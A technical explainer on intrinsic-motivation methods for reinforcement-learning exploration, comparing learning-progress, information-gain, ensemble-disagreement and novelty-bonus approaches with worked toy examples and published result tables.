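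A thousand numbers from room B take 1,000 bits to store one by one. If 0 and 1 alternate, the agent can store just that rule and the first number, which takes far fewer bits, so finding the rule earns it almost 1,000 bits of reward. A thousand coin flips still take about 1,000 bits however long the agent studies them, and room A's history is short from the start. Schmidhuber gives the same two extremes. An agent that sits in the dark and an agent in front of white noise both have boring data, because neither can compress it any further. He calls data interesting while its description is getting shorter, and calls an unusually large reduction a "discovery". His example is Newton's law of gravity, a short rule that compresses many observations of falling objects.

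Schmidhuber argues that storing an agent's full history is realistic. By his estimate, half the capacity of a human brain could record a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second. Retesting the model on all of that history is harder. An agent that did so after every step would make over 600 million predictions in its first 35,000 steps. Practical methods therefore estimate learning progress from a small part of the history, and they differ in which errors they compare.

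### Tracking progress region by region

A robot hardly ever meets the same situation twice, so to measure its learning it has to pool its errors over similar situations. Pooling them over all situations doesn't work, because an agent's average error falls from 0.25 to zero when it walks from room C to room A, even though it hasn't learned anything.

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner's answer in 2007 was to divide the space of situations and actions into regions and keep a separate error record for each. Desvaux and colleagues describe how this worked in their playground experiment with a robot:

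1. A prediction module learns what the robot will sense after an action, such as a leg movement.
2. A second module tracks how the prediction errors change in each region.
3. The reward for acting in a region is proportional to the fall in its errors.
4. The robot usually chooses actions with high estimated progress, but sometimes tries others in case they have become rewarding.

The robot also had to find the regions itself, by splitting its experience into more and more categories. It moved from simple activities to more complex ones without being given that order. The reward should lead to this behaviour, since an easy activity stops producing reward once the robot can predict it.

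The agent's behavior depends heavily on how the rooms are divided into regions. If one region covered both room B and room C, its average error would fall from 0.25 to 0.125. The agent would count that drop as progress and could spend half its visits on coin flips.

### Comparing a new model with an old one

If the world model is a neural network, the agent can keep an earlier copy and compare how well the two versions predict the same observation. In *World Discovery Models*, Azar, Piot and colleagues (2019) call this approach prediction gain and list a 2012 paper by Lopes and others among its sources. They consider prediction gain fundamentally harder to train than a reward for prediction error.

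Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, identify one reason. To compare the current model with the one from δ updates ago, the agent has to store every version in between, and they found more than three impractical. Versions so close together make nearly the same predictions, so there is hardly any signal. Their alternative, γ-progress, keeps a single old model and moves it slowly towards the new one:

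θ_old ← γθ_old + (1 − γ)θ_new

With γ = 0.9995, the old model is a blend of past versions that are about 2,000 updates old on average. Storing it takes only as much memory as one extra copy of the model. BYOL-Explore uses the same kind of slowly updated copy to produce prediction targets, but here the old model gives the earlier error.

Kim and colleagues tested this on an agent that stands in the middle of a virtual room and can only turn its head. Each quarter of the room shows a different behaviour. For example, a ball might stay still, swing back and forth, move at random, or chase another ball. The agent can see only one quarter at a time, so it has to choose what to watch. The table shows how many times better its final world model was than that of an agent that looked around at random, averaged over eight versions of the lifelike behaviour.

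| Reward | One noisy quarter | Three noisy quarters |
|---|---|---|
| γ-progress | 7.8 | 13.8 |
| Progress since the last update | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Random network distillation | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Prediction error | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Rewarding prediction error made the agent stare at noise in all eight versions. Rewarding progress since the last update never did this, but in seven of the eight versions it left the agent with no clear preference for anything. The averages for γ-progress are uncertain, with standard errors of 3.6 and 5.3, and the learning curves come from the best five of ten runs. The agent also received the exact positions of the objects in view instead of images, and received information in advance about which objects affected each other.

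### What does the latest observation add?

Azar and colleagues' own method, NDIGO, compares two predictions by the same model. One uses everything the agent has seen up to now, and the other leaves out the latest observation. If L is the loss, −ln p, for predicting what the agent will see H steps later, the reward is

r = L(without the latest observation) − L(with it)

Seeing white noise now doesn't help predict white noise later, so both losses are large and cancel out. Suppose room B alternates between 0 and 1 but starts with a random number in each episode. Once the model has learned the rule, the first look lets the agent predict every later number, which gives a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69. Further looks add no reward. The reward returns in the next episode because the starting number is chosen at random again, so it measures what the agent finds out about the current situation and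 does not fade when the model stops improving. Before the model has learned the rule, it can't use the first number, and the reward is zero.

In one test, an agent had 400 steps to explore five rooms. One room contained an object whose position changed between episodes, and another contained an object that jumped about at random. The table shows how many steps the trained agent spent with each object in view.

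| Reward | Fixed object | Random object |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 14 | 25 |
| Prediction error | 0.1 | 158 |
| Prediction gain | 27 | 23 |
| ICM | 145 | 24 |
| NDIGO, four steps ahead | 300 | 1 |

Prediction gain did little better than random actions. It compared the current model with a copy at most two updates old, so the result is more evidence against using such a short gap than against rewarding learning progress.

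With NDIGO, it is hard to choose how many steps ahead the agent should predict. When Azar and colleagues replaced the jumping object with one that drifted one cell at a time, the agents that predicted one or two steps ahead watched it for over 350 of the 400 steps and almost never found the fixed object. The drifting object's current position helps to predict its next one, so watching it kept earning them reward. The current position is much less helpful for predicting four steps ahead, and the agent that predicted that far ignored the drifting object. In a longer maze, however, agents predicting one or two steps ahead reached the last room in most episodes, while those predicting five or ten steps ahead never did.

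### Predicting the old error

Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), the method that Hou and colleagues compared with noise subtraction, doesn't keep an old model at all. It keeps the old model's errors:

1. The agent stores the logarithm of each prediction error, together with the observation and the action, in a queue of limited length.
2. A second network, the error model, learns to predict these errors. Because they date from before the world model's latest round of training, it estimates how large the error used to be.
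3. The reward is this estimate minus the logarithm of the current error.

Like Oudeyer's regions, the error model pools errors from similar situations, but it needs no explicit boundaries. It also averages out some of the noise. In room C, it learns the typical error, and the actual errors scatter around that value, so the reward averages zero. The logarithm keeps the signal from shrinking as the world model improves: halving the error gives a reward of 0.69 whether the error falls from 0.2 to 0.1 or from 0.02 to 0.01.

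Hou and colleagues prove, for a model with Gaussian noise, that the reward is at least a constant multiple of information gain. Without the averaging, the reward could be negative even when the agent had learned something. The proof gives only a lower bound on the reward, so a large reward doesn't guarantee that the agent learned a lot.

In the Mountain Car test with noise, LPM covered 67%, the highest of seven methods. The runner-up, which rewards disagreement among several models, covered 61%. That lead is not convincing, because each method had five runs and LPM's standard deviation was 15 points. Without noise, LPM covered 77% and came fifth, while the best method covered 91%. LPM's advantage is that noise lowered its coverage by only 10 points.

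Results over ten runs in a 3-D maze with 2,176 places to visit follow the same pattern. LPM visited the most places both when one wall showed random pixels and when standing still replaced the view with a random photograph. It came a close second without noise. It also started scoring in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while random network distillation took 50 million in the same test.

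### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang return to the idea of measuring progress over the whole history. Their ideal reward after each update is the total fall in error on everything the agent has visited so far. Added up over a whole training run, this sum simplifies. Suppose the error on one observation goes from 0.25 to 0.20, then to 0.12 and finally to 0.05. The three improvements are 0.05, 0.08 and 0.07, and their total is 0.25 − 0.05. All the steps in between cancel, so each visit contributes

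error at the time of the visit − error at the end of training

The agent can measure the first term but not the second, so a small network, the critic, learns to predict the second from the error that remains just after each update. The reward is the current error minus the critic's prediction. With an accurate critic, the reward on a first visit to room B would be 0.25, a hundred times the progress made in one visit. In room C it would be 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

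Two older rewards approximate this one. Prediction error is this reward with the final error set to zero everywhere, and one-step progress uses the error after the next update in place of the final error.

Curiosity-Critic also resembles noise subtraction and has a similar weakness. Early in training, the error just after an update is large even in learnable places, so the critic's estimate for them is too high. Bhaskara and Wang expect the estimate to improve quickly, because judging how hard something is to predict is easier than predicting it. In their experiment, the estimate for noisy places was within 5% of the true value after 400 steps.

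That experiment used a 30 by 30 grid in which every cell shows a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. The pattern is fixed for each cell in the left half and random at every visit in the right half. The agent started on the noisy side of the boundary and took 35,000 steps. The table shows the world model's final error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs, and how much of the last 5,000 steps the agent spent there.

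| Reward | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| One-step progress | 2.94 | 32% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 59% |
| Random network distillation on position | 2.22 | 53% |
| None (random actions) | 2.35 | 43% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 71% |
| Curiosity-Critic with the true noise level | 1.74 | 95% |

An error of 7.1 is what a model gets by predicting 0.5 for every pixel, so the agent rewarded for prediction error had learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. The agent rewarded for one-step progress did far better, but still worse than one that acted at random. Its reward measures how much the error falls on the pattern the model has just trained on, so every coin flip in room C produces false progress.

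The time spent in the learnable half doesn't fully explain the errors. The agent with visit counts spent more time there than the random one and ended with more than twice the error. An agent with a simpler critic, a table with one entry per cell, spent only 32% of its time there, like the one-step progress agent, and reached an error of 1.91. The order of the visits must also matter, perhaps because a network that trains on one observation at a time forgets earlier ones. The grid also makes it easy for random actions to reach the learnable half, which begins next to the starting cell, and Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method on anything larger.

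### Forgetting looks like a chance to learn

Suppose the agent learns the rule in room B, leaves, and forgets it while its network trains on something else. The error in room B rises back to 0.25, and when the agent returns, it can earn the same reward for progress again. It received no negative reward while the error was rising, because it wasn't in room B. It could keep forgetting and relearning the rule, earning reward each time without any lasting improvement. A reward computed over the whole history would subtract the increase in error when it happened. Curiosity-Critic's practical version doesn't, because it uses only the current observation.

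Forgetting can also be a good reason to return to an activity. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the usual signed formula may be sub-optimal and propose using the size of the change regardless of direction. The agent then also practices activities it is getting worse at. However, the changes must be averaged before taking the absolute value. In room C, swings of +0.05 and −0.05 average zero, but their absolute values average 0.05.

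### Progress towards goals

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, use the absolute version for an agent that chooses its own goals. They measure progress as the change in how often the agent succeeds at a goal, without using prediction error. The agent is a small language model in a text world called Little-Zoo, where it can pick things up, grow plants with water, and feed animals to make them grow. Of the 25,000 goals in the experiments, about 80% were impossible, for instance because the scene contained no water, and only about 25 (0.1%) involved growing a carnivore.

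To measure progress directly, the agent would have to keep testing itself on every goal. Even one attempt at each goal per 1,000 training episodes would mean spending 25 times as many episodes on testing as on training. Recording results only for the goals it happens to practise requires no extra episodes, but gives the agent no measure of its progress on the others.

MAGELLAN trains a second copy of the language model to read a goal and estimate the agent's chance of success, based on recent attempts. It also keeps earlier versions of this estimator. The progress on a goal g is

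|estimated success at g now − estimated success at g earlier|

Goals with similar meanings have similar representations in the language model, so success at growing one plant raises the estimate for other plants. The agent then picks goals in proportion to their estimated progress, but makes some choices at random. This follows a scheme Lopes and Oudeyer proposed in 2012, which treats each activity as a slot machine whose reward is recent progress.

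After 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach 90% success in all four kinds of task. A version in which experts had sorted the goals into groups, with the impossible ones kept separate, learned faster because it could skip the impossible group. When MAGELLAN isn't making progress on any goal, it has to choose at random, and four out of five random goals are impossible. Learning progress helps an agent continue with something that is working, but it doesn't help it find the first success.

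MAGELLAN's estimates for new goals were off by an average of 0.01 for picking things up and 0.30 for growing carnivores, the rarest and hardest type of goal. Gaven and colleagues advise against applying their findings to real-world settings because they used a small model in a controlled environment.

### Do people follow learning progress?

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, gave 382 people a choice like the one in the three-room world. Participants guessed which food different monsters liked. In three families of monsters, the preferences followed rules of increasing difficulty, and in the fourth they were random. After trying each family 15 times, participants made 250 guesses, choosing which family to guess about each time.

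The model that best fitted most people's choices combined their success rate with their learning progress, measured as the change in success over the last 15 guesses at a family. People who mainly sought out low success rates spent much of their time on the random family, and 35% of them mastered all three learnable ones, compared with 64% of those who mainly followed progress. Ten and colleagues grouped people by the choices they made, so the comparison doesn't prove that following progress caused the better results.

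Half the participants were told to learn as much as possible for a test. They learned slightly more on average, but they spent 37% of their time on the random family, compared with 23% for the other half.

Two further studies used patterns that were learnable but noisy. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues) found that people were more likely to stay with an activity while they were making progress on it. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 children played a hiding game on a touchscreen. They preferred characters that were newer to them and offered more progress, and children who cared more about progress tended to learn better.

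## How can an agent plan towards what it does not yet know?

An agent can measure its learning progress only in places where it has already collected data. To plan a visit to a new place, it has to estimate how much it would learn there. The standard measure is expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 for judging experiments. It is how much the agent expects an observation to change its beliefs about how the world works.

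### Information gain

Suppose the agent considers many possible world models, each with a probability, and let w be the parameters of the correct one. If the agent takes action a in state s, the expected information gain is the mutual information between the next observation s′ and w:

I(s′; w | s, a) = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of each model's prediction

The first term is the total uncertainty about what will happen next. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew which model was correct, so it is aleatoric. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the epistemic uncertainty.

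Suppose an agent has two equally probable models left for a room that shows either 0 or 1. If one model gives 0 a probability of 100% and the other gives it 0%, the average prediction is 50:50, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's own entropy is zero. The gain is 1 bit, because one look shows which model is correct. If both models predict a fair coin flip, the average prediction is still 50:50, but each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the gain is zero. The first case is room B with two candidate rules left, and the second is room C. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that a reward of this kind falls to zero once the agent is certain enough about its environment.

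A neural network has far too many possible settings to average over, so practical methods approximate. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016), an early example, uses a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight is a bell curve with a mean and a width instead of a single number. After every real step, the agent calculates how training on that step would shift the curves, and its reward is the KL divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones. Houthooft and colleagues also showed that Schmidhuber's compression progress is the same divergence in the opposite direction, if the network's beliefs are exact. Swapping one for the other made no significant difference in their experiments.

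VIME clearly outperformed random exploration on control tasks with very sparse rewards, where agents that only added noise to their actions almost never reached the goal. But how efficiently it explores depends on the quality of its approximation. When *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) replaced VIME's network with one that models uncertainty better and left the rest of the agent unchanged, exploration became considerably more efficient on all three tasks tested.

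### Disagreement between models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used a simpler approximation. Their agent trains five ordinary networks to predict the next observation's features. Each network starts from different random weights and trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The networks come to agree where there is plenty of data and differ where there is little. The intrinsic reward is their ensemble disagreement, the variance of their predictions:

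r = average of ‖fₖ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

where fₖ is the prediction of network k and f̄ is the average over all the networks.

The table applies this to five models that each predict the probability of a 1. The last column gives the squared error of their average prediction on a coin flip.

| Predictions | Variance | Information gain | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.26 bits | 0.25 |
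| 0.4, 0.45, 0.5, 0.55, 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.014 bits | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The prediction error stays the same, but variance and information gain shrink almost in proportion to each other, and both reach zero once all five models have learned that the coin averages 0.5.

Pathak and colleagues tested this on predictable and random pairs of handwritten digits, similar to those Hou and colleagues later used. After enough training, disagreement was close to zero for both kinds of pair, while prediction error stayed higher for the random ones. In the nine-room maze, disagreement did about as well as prediction error when the television was absent and better when it was present. It also did better in Atari games with sticky actions. An ensemble that needed less compute, made by randomly switching off parts of one network, did worse than separate networks.

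Another practical advantage of disagreement is that its formula doesn't contain the next observation. The agent can therefore calculate how a small change in its action would change the reward, and adjust its policy directly instead of by trial and error. Pathak and colleagues tried this on a real robot arm that could push or grasp at any point on a table, which gave it about 1.6 million possible actions. After 700 attempts with training objects, the robot touched unfamiliar objects in 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an agent with a prediction-error reward.

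The gap between 67% and 1% exaggerates the value of disagreement, because the prediction-error agent also had to learn by trial and error rather than by direct adjustment. In simulation, where both versions of the agent used disagreement, the one trained by direct adjustment learned about ten times faster than the one trained by trial and error. *Implicit Generative Modeling for Efficient Exploration* (2019) repeated that comparison on three other simulated tasks and found that direct adjustment helped there too, though its own method needed even less data.

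### Planning instead of reacting

If the reward doesn't depend on the outcome, the agent can compute it for places it has only imagined. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018) built their method, MAX, on this idea in *Model-Based Active Exploration*. They call an agent reactive if it has to come across something new by accident before its reward can draw it back there. By then the model has trained on the new place, so the agent pursues a shrinking reward and later has to unlearn the behavior. An active agent looks for disagreement in simulation and deliberately goes where it finds it.

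MAX uses its ensemble as the simulator. At each imagined step, it generates the next state with a randomly chosen model and scores the step by the entropy formula above. It trains an exploration policy on these steps, follows that policy in the real environment, retrains the models on the new data and repeats the process. For continuous states, the entropy of the average prediction has no exact formula, so MAX substitutes Rényi entropy, which does. *Active Exploration in Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2024) points out that this version of entropy gives too much weight to probable outcomes and ignores improbable ones.

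The first test was a chain of 50 states, with the effects of "left" and "right" swapped in about half of them. MAX tried every transition within about 15 episodes, while two DQN-based methods had tried 40% of them after 60 episodes. Those two methods were also pursuing the task reward, so they weren't only exploring. When Shyam and colleagues made the leftmost state random, MAX still explored the chain, but more slowly.

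A fairer comparison had a simulated four-legged robot walk through a maze. MAX reached the far end in 40 episodes, by which time the reactive agents were about halfway. One reactive agent used the same disagreement reward as MAX and lacked only the imagined practice, so planning itself made a difference. But no agent could then use its model to solve tasks in the maze, partly because small prediction errors build up over a long plan.

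### Plan2Explore

MAX needed a short list of exact measurements, such as joint angles. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, made the idea work from camera images. Their agent, Plan2Explore, repeats five steps:

1. It trains a world model on everything it has recorded. The model compresses each 64 by 64 image into features, combines them with its memory into a latent state, and predicts how that state changes with each action.
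2. It trains an ensemble of five small networks. Each one takes a latent state and an action and predicts the features of the next image.
3. It imagines trajectories, starting from situations it has recorded and running the world model forward. The reward at each imagined step is the ensemble's disagreement.
4. It trains a policy on these trajectories, along with a value network that estimates the disagreement still to come.
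5. It follows the policy in the real environment and adds the results to its records.

Sekar and colleagues also explain why variance can replace information gain here. They treat each network's prediction as a bell curve of fixed width, which makes the second term of the formula constant. Information gain is then largest when the average of these curves is most spread out, which happens when their centres are far apart.

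When the agent receives a reward function for a task, it uses the function to label its recorded experience and trains a network to predict the reward from the latent state. It then trains a new policy in imagination to maximise the predicted reward. In the zero-shot test, the agent gets no further practice in the environment. In the few-shot test, it may collect some episodes of the task.

The agents controlled simulated bodies, such as a walker and a cheetah, on tasks with a maximum score of 1,000. They explored for 3.5 million steps in the zero-shot test. In the few-shot test, they explored for 1 million steps and then practised the task for 150,000. Dreamer, the learning algorithm inside Plan2Explore, was trained with the task reward throughout, for the same total number of steps.

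| Agent | Zero-shot, 20 tasks | Few-shot, 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 342 | 155 |
| MAX, adapted to images | not run on all tasks | 210 |
| Retrospective disagreement | not run on all tasks | 259 |
| Prediction error | 489 | 538 |
| Plan2Explore | 564 | 644 |
| Dreamer with task reward | 695 | 700 |

Retrospective disagreement uses the same reward as Plan2Explore but plans only one step beyond what the agent has recorded. It scored 259, compared with 644 for Plan2Explore, and this gap is the best evidence here that planning towards expected novelty helps.

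Sekar and colleagues write that Plan2Explore almost matches the agent given task reward. On average it reached 81% of that agent's score zero-shot and 92% few-shot, but it did much worse on some tasks. For example, it scored 183 against 921 at making a four-legged robot walk. Its average lead over prediction error is also less reliable than it looks, because it scored higher on only 12 of the 20 zero-shot tasks and half of the lead comes from one task, swinging up a pendulum, where it scored 793 against 57. Each result is from three runs.

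Exploring without a task produced a more versatile model. Sekar and colleagues trained a Dreamer agent only to run forward with the cheetah, then tested it on running backward and flipping in both directions. On these new tasks it did about as badly as an agent that had collected its data at random, whereas Plan2Explore did well on all four tasks.

### Does disagreement really ignore noise?

Networks trained on enough coin flips all predict the average. Before then, they disagree because each has trained on a slightly different sample. After n visits to room C, the variance of their predictions is about 0.25/n, so it falls to 0.025 after 10 visits and 0.0025 after 100. The coin flips therefore attract an agent rewarded for this disagreement only temporarily, and usually weakly. Over the first 100 visits, the agent collects a total reward of about 1 from the coin flips, compared with 25 for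 an agent rewarded for prediction error.

The disagreement is larger when the noise is larger. With a coin that shows 0 or 10, it is 25/n, so after 100 visits it is still 0.25, three times that of the five models in the first row of the table, which had plenty to learn. The coin's disagreement would stay above theirs for about 300 visits. Sekar and colleagues argue that their reward still works when the noise varies from state to state, because it measures information about the average outcome. But information gain compares the models' spread with the size of the noise, and plain variance doesn't. Divided by the variance of its own noise, either coin's disagreement is 1/n.

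How the agent computes the variance also matters. In one variant that Shyam and colleagues tested, each model generated random outcomes, and the agent measured how much the resulting trajectories varied. In room C, these outcomes would keep varying even if all the models agreed that the chance was 50%. This variant explored the maze more slowly than MAX.

Models can also agree and be wrong. If none of the five models has enough memory to learn an alternating rule in room B, they all come to predict 0.5, disagreement falls to zero, and the agent leaves without learning the rule. Training the models on different samples doesn't prevent this, because they all share the same weakness.

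Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, tested Plan2Explore with noise that the agent could trigger. On three tasks in small grid worlds, it kept succeeding while five other rewards, including ICM and random network distillation, fell to almost no successes. But in a maze task with a simulated ant, noise reduced the area that Plan2Explore covered. Disagreement is therefore much more resistant to noise than prediction error is, but not immune in practice.

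The protection also takes more computing resources, since the agent has to train several models. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020) found that MAX outperformed the paper's own method with 16 or more models but did worse than it with small ensembles. A vision model for a robot can fill a whole graphics processor, so training 16 of them may be impractical. Plan2Explore avoids most of the extra computation because its five networks are small and share one large world model.

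### Playing with objects

A robot left alone with a few blocks can spend a long time waving its arm in empty space. *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius, 2022) addresses this by changing the models in the ensemble. Its method, CEE-US, uses graph neural networks, which treat each object as a separate node and compute how each pair of objects interacts. What such a model learns about one block also applies to other blocks. At each step, the agent searches for the sequence of actions over which the ensemble's predictions disagree most, takes the first action and searches again.

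With these models, disagreement soon concentrated around the objects. The simulated robot arm began moving blocks repeatedly after 16,000 steps, picked them up after about 60,000, and was throwing and flipping them after 100,000. An ensemble of ordinary networks with the same planner took much longer to show similar behaviour. Agents that learned an exploration policy without planning, including one rewarded for disagreement, rarely touched the blocks even after 600,000 steps.

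After this free play, Sancaktar and colleagues had the planner maximize a task reward instead of disagreement, without further training. In a simpler world with a ball-shaped agent, the task was to push four objects to one spot.

| Rounds of free play | CEE-US | Ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 8% |
| 250 | 91% | 90% |

The structure therefore reduced the amount of experience the agent needed without much improving the final result on this task. But it also let the agent handle three or five objects after playing with four, which the ordinary networks couldn't do because their input has a fixed size. With the robot arm, the agent could stack and throw blocks after the equivalent of about 6.5 hours of play. Sancaktar and colleagues gave the agent the exact position of every object instead of images. The limited length of its plans also restricts how complex its behaviour can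 become.

### Adding a task reward

Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, used disagreement to help an agent that already has a task. They added an upper bound on information gain to the task reward, with one term for each number the models predict:

bonus = Σ log(1 + model variance / noise variance)

This ratio gives the same bonus for a coin that shows 0 or 1 as for one that shows 0 or 10. The models also predict the task reward, so the agent explores where it is uncertain about the reward as well as about the next state.

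The weight β of an intrinsic reward is usually hard to choose. MaxInfoRL adjusts it during training by comparing the current policy with a slowly updated copy. If the current policy's expected information gain is lower than the copy's, the weight rises. Sukhija and colleagues tested an earlier automatic method that soon cut the weight to zero, and the agent stopped exploring.

MaxInfoRL adds the bonus to SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous control. In tests that penalized large movements, the agent could easily learn to do nothing, because every attempt lowered its score until it found the reward. Plain SAC did poorly, especially at balancing a pole or walking, and MaxInfoRL did best. On a task where a simulated humanoid only had to stand, which needs little exploration, MaxInfoRL learned slightly more slowly than SAC. SAC has no world model, so training an ensemble just for the bonus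 adds computation. The agent uses these models only to calculate the bonus, not to plan.

### Not paying twice for the same discovery

Plan2Explore and MAX score each imagined step as if the agent had learned nothing from the steps before it. If the ensemble disagrees about what lies behind a door, a plan that opens the door five times earns the full reward each time, although the first look would resolve most of the disagreement. Shyam and colleagues noticed this in the chain environment, where MAX planned to go back and forth between two uncertain states instead of visiting many.

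Conditional information gain (CIG), the method that Joseph and colleagues introduced in 2026, subtracts what the earlier steps of the plan would already have revealed:

r = log(disagreement + noise − part explained by earlier steps)

The agent estimates that part from the pattern of disagreement. If the same models predict too high at both steps, and by similar amounts, the agent would learn the same thing from both. With a disagreement of 0.08 and noise of 0.02, the number inside the logarithm is 0.10 on the first step. If the second step repeats the first, the first explains 0.08²/0.10 = 0.064 of the second step's 0.10, which leaves 0.036. If the second step is unrelated to the first, it keeps the full 0.10.

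A small ensemble also limits how much information a plan can be rewarded for gaining. With five models, finding out which one is correct takes at most log₂ 5 bits, or about 2.3, and a single detailed observation could provide all of them, leaving nothing to reward later in the plan. Joseph and colleagues get around this by adding up the disagreement over all features before comparing steps, which discards some detail. Without this summing, the simulated ant stopped covering new ground early in training.

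Over twelve tasks, CIG had the best overall score of the seven methods compared. In a grid world with several rooms, it solved the task about ten times as often as Plan2Explore, which used the same ensemble. In the ant maze, it kept nearly all of its coverage with noise. It did less well where steps in a plan seldom repeat each other. On one task with few possible arrangements of objects, Plan2Explore covered everything sooner. On an obstructed maze, a method that rewarded spreading visits evenly succeeded about twice as often as CIG, but adding noise removed this advantage.

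All these plans were only about 15 imagined steps long. The computation needed for the correction grows with the cube of the number of steps, so it may become impractical for agents that learn from real episodes of several hundred steps.

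## Should novelty count within one episode or over a whole lifetime?

Visit counts, pseudo-counts and random network distillation (RND) all measure lifelong novelty by comparing an observation with everything the agent has seen in training. Episodic novelty compares it only with what the agent has seen in the current episode. Each measure can fail where the other works, as the three rooms show.

Suppose one of the rooms contains a prize. The lifelong bonus for the nth visit to a room is 1/√n, counting visits across all episodes. The episodic bonus is 1 for the first visit to a room in each episode and 0 for repeat visits within that episode.

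If the prize is always in room C and an episode lasts one visit, the episodic bonus is 1 whichever room the agent picks, so an agent that starts with room A can keep going there forever. The lifelong bonus for room A drops to 0.71 on the second visit, while the bonus for rooms B and C is still 1, so the agent finds the prize within three episodes.

Suppose the prize now moves to a random room at the start of each episode, and an episode lasts for three visits. After 2,500 visits to each room, the lifelong bonus is about 0.02 everywhere, and one more visit hardly changes it. Three visits to room A give a total bonus of 0.06, and so does one visit to each room, so the bonus no longer encourages the agent to search. The episodic bonus gives a total of 1 for staying in room A and 3 for visiting all three rooms, in every episode. With only three rooms, the agent would have learned to look for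 the prize long before the lifelong bonus flattened out. In a large maze, where finding the first reward may take millions of steps, the bonus might flatten out before the agent learns to search.

### Losing the way back

A lifelong bonus runs out as the agent collects it. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, argue that this can cause detachment, where an agent is cut off from places it has only half explored. In their example, an agent starts each episode between two mazes. It learns to cross half of the west maze, and then a few random actions take it into the east maze, where there is plenty of bonus to collect. By the time it has explored the whole east maze, its network has probably forgotten the route through the west one. It has also collected most of the bonus along that route, so too little is left to draw it back to where it stopped.

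A related problem is called derailment. An agent typically returns to a promising place by rerunning the policy that took it there, but that policy includes random actions, which the agent relies on to discover anything new. If 1% of its actions are random and the route requires 300 exact moves, it completes the route without a random action in only 5% of its attempts.

Go-Explore avoids both problems by keeping an archive of the places it has reached. It groups similar frames into cells by shrinking each frame to a coarse grey image, 11 by 8 pixels in the 2019 version. Then it repeats four steps:

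1. It picks a cell from the archive, preferring promising ones, such as those with few visits.
2. It returns there without exploring on the way, by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
3. It takes random actions from there, usually repeating the previous one so that it keeps moving in the same direction.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive, and replaces the stored route to a known cell if it has found a better one.

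The result is a list of action sequences that work only if the game responds exactly the same way each time. A second phase therefore trains a policy to imitate the best sequences in a version of the game with sticky actions. The table shows average scores achieved without game-specific knowledge in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020).

| Game | Best earlier method | Go-Explore | Average human |
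|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 43,791 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 6,954 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 26,364 | 95,756 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 19,671 | 12,326 |
| Venture | 1,916 | 2,281 | 1,187 |

The researchers defined the cells by the character's room and position, and for Montezuma's Revenge they also included the level and the keys the character held. With these cells, the average score rose to 1.7 million on Montezuma's Revenge, where the human record was 1.2 million, and to 102,571 on Pitfall.

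A test with a simulated robot arm compares Go-Explore more directly with a novelty bonus. The arm had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves. An agent with a count bonus used the same cells and trained for a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's search, but it never learned to grasp the object reliably and never received the task reward.

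Part of this advantage comes from restoring saved states, which the count-bonus agent couldn't do. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that returns to a cell by following a learned policy. With the game-specific cells, it averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall. These scores are far below those of the version that restores states, but well above the average human's. Remembering where to return is therefore useful even when the agent can't restore a saved state.

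An episodic bonus is another remedy for detachment. The record is empty at the start of every episode, so the agent can receive the bonus again along the route through the west maze and still has a reason to follow it.

### A new map in every episode

Montezuma's Revenge has the same rooms in every game, but many newer test environments are procedurally generated, so each episode has a new layout. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) point out in *RIDE* that a count bonus gives little guidance in such environments, because even a different wall texture can make a state count as new.

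Counting only the agent's position avoids this, but then the counts carry over from one map to the next. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, measured how much this hurts performance. They used MiniHack, a set of small tasks built on the dungeon game NetHack. In the MultiRoom task, the agent must get through six rooms to a goal, and touching the lava walls ends the episode. They drew each episode's map at random from a fixed set and varied the size of the set. The table shows the average reward over five runs; the best possible is about 1.

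| Number of maps | Lifelong count | Episodic count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| New map every episode | 0.00 | 0.87 |

Ten maps were enough to make the lifelong bonus useless. The episodic scores show no clear trend, and with five runs the differences among them may be due to chance.

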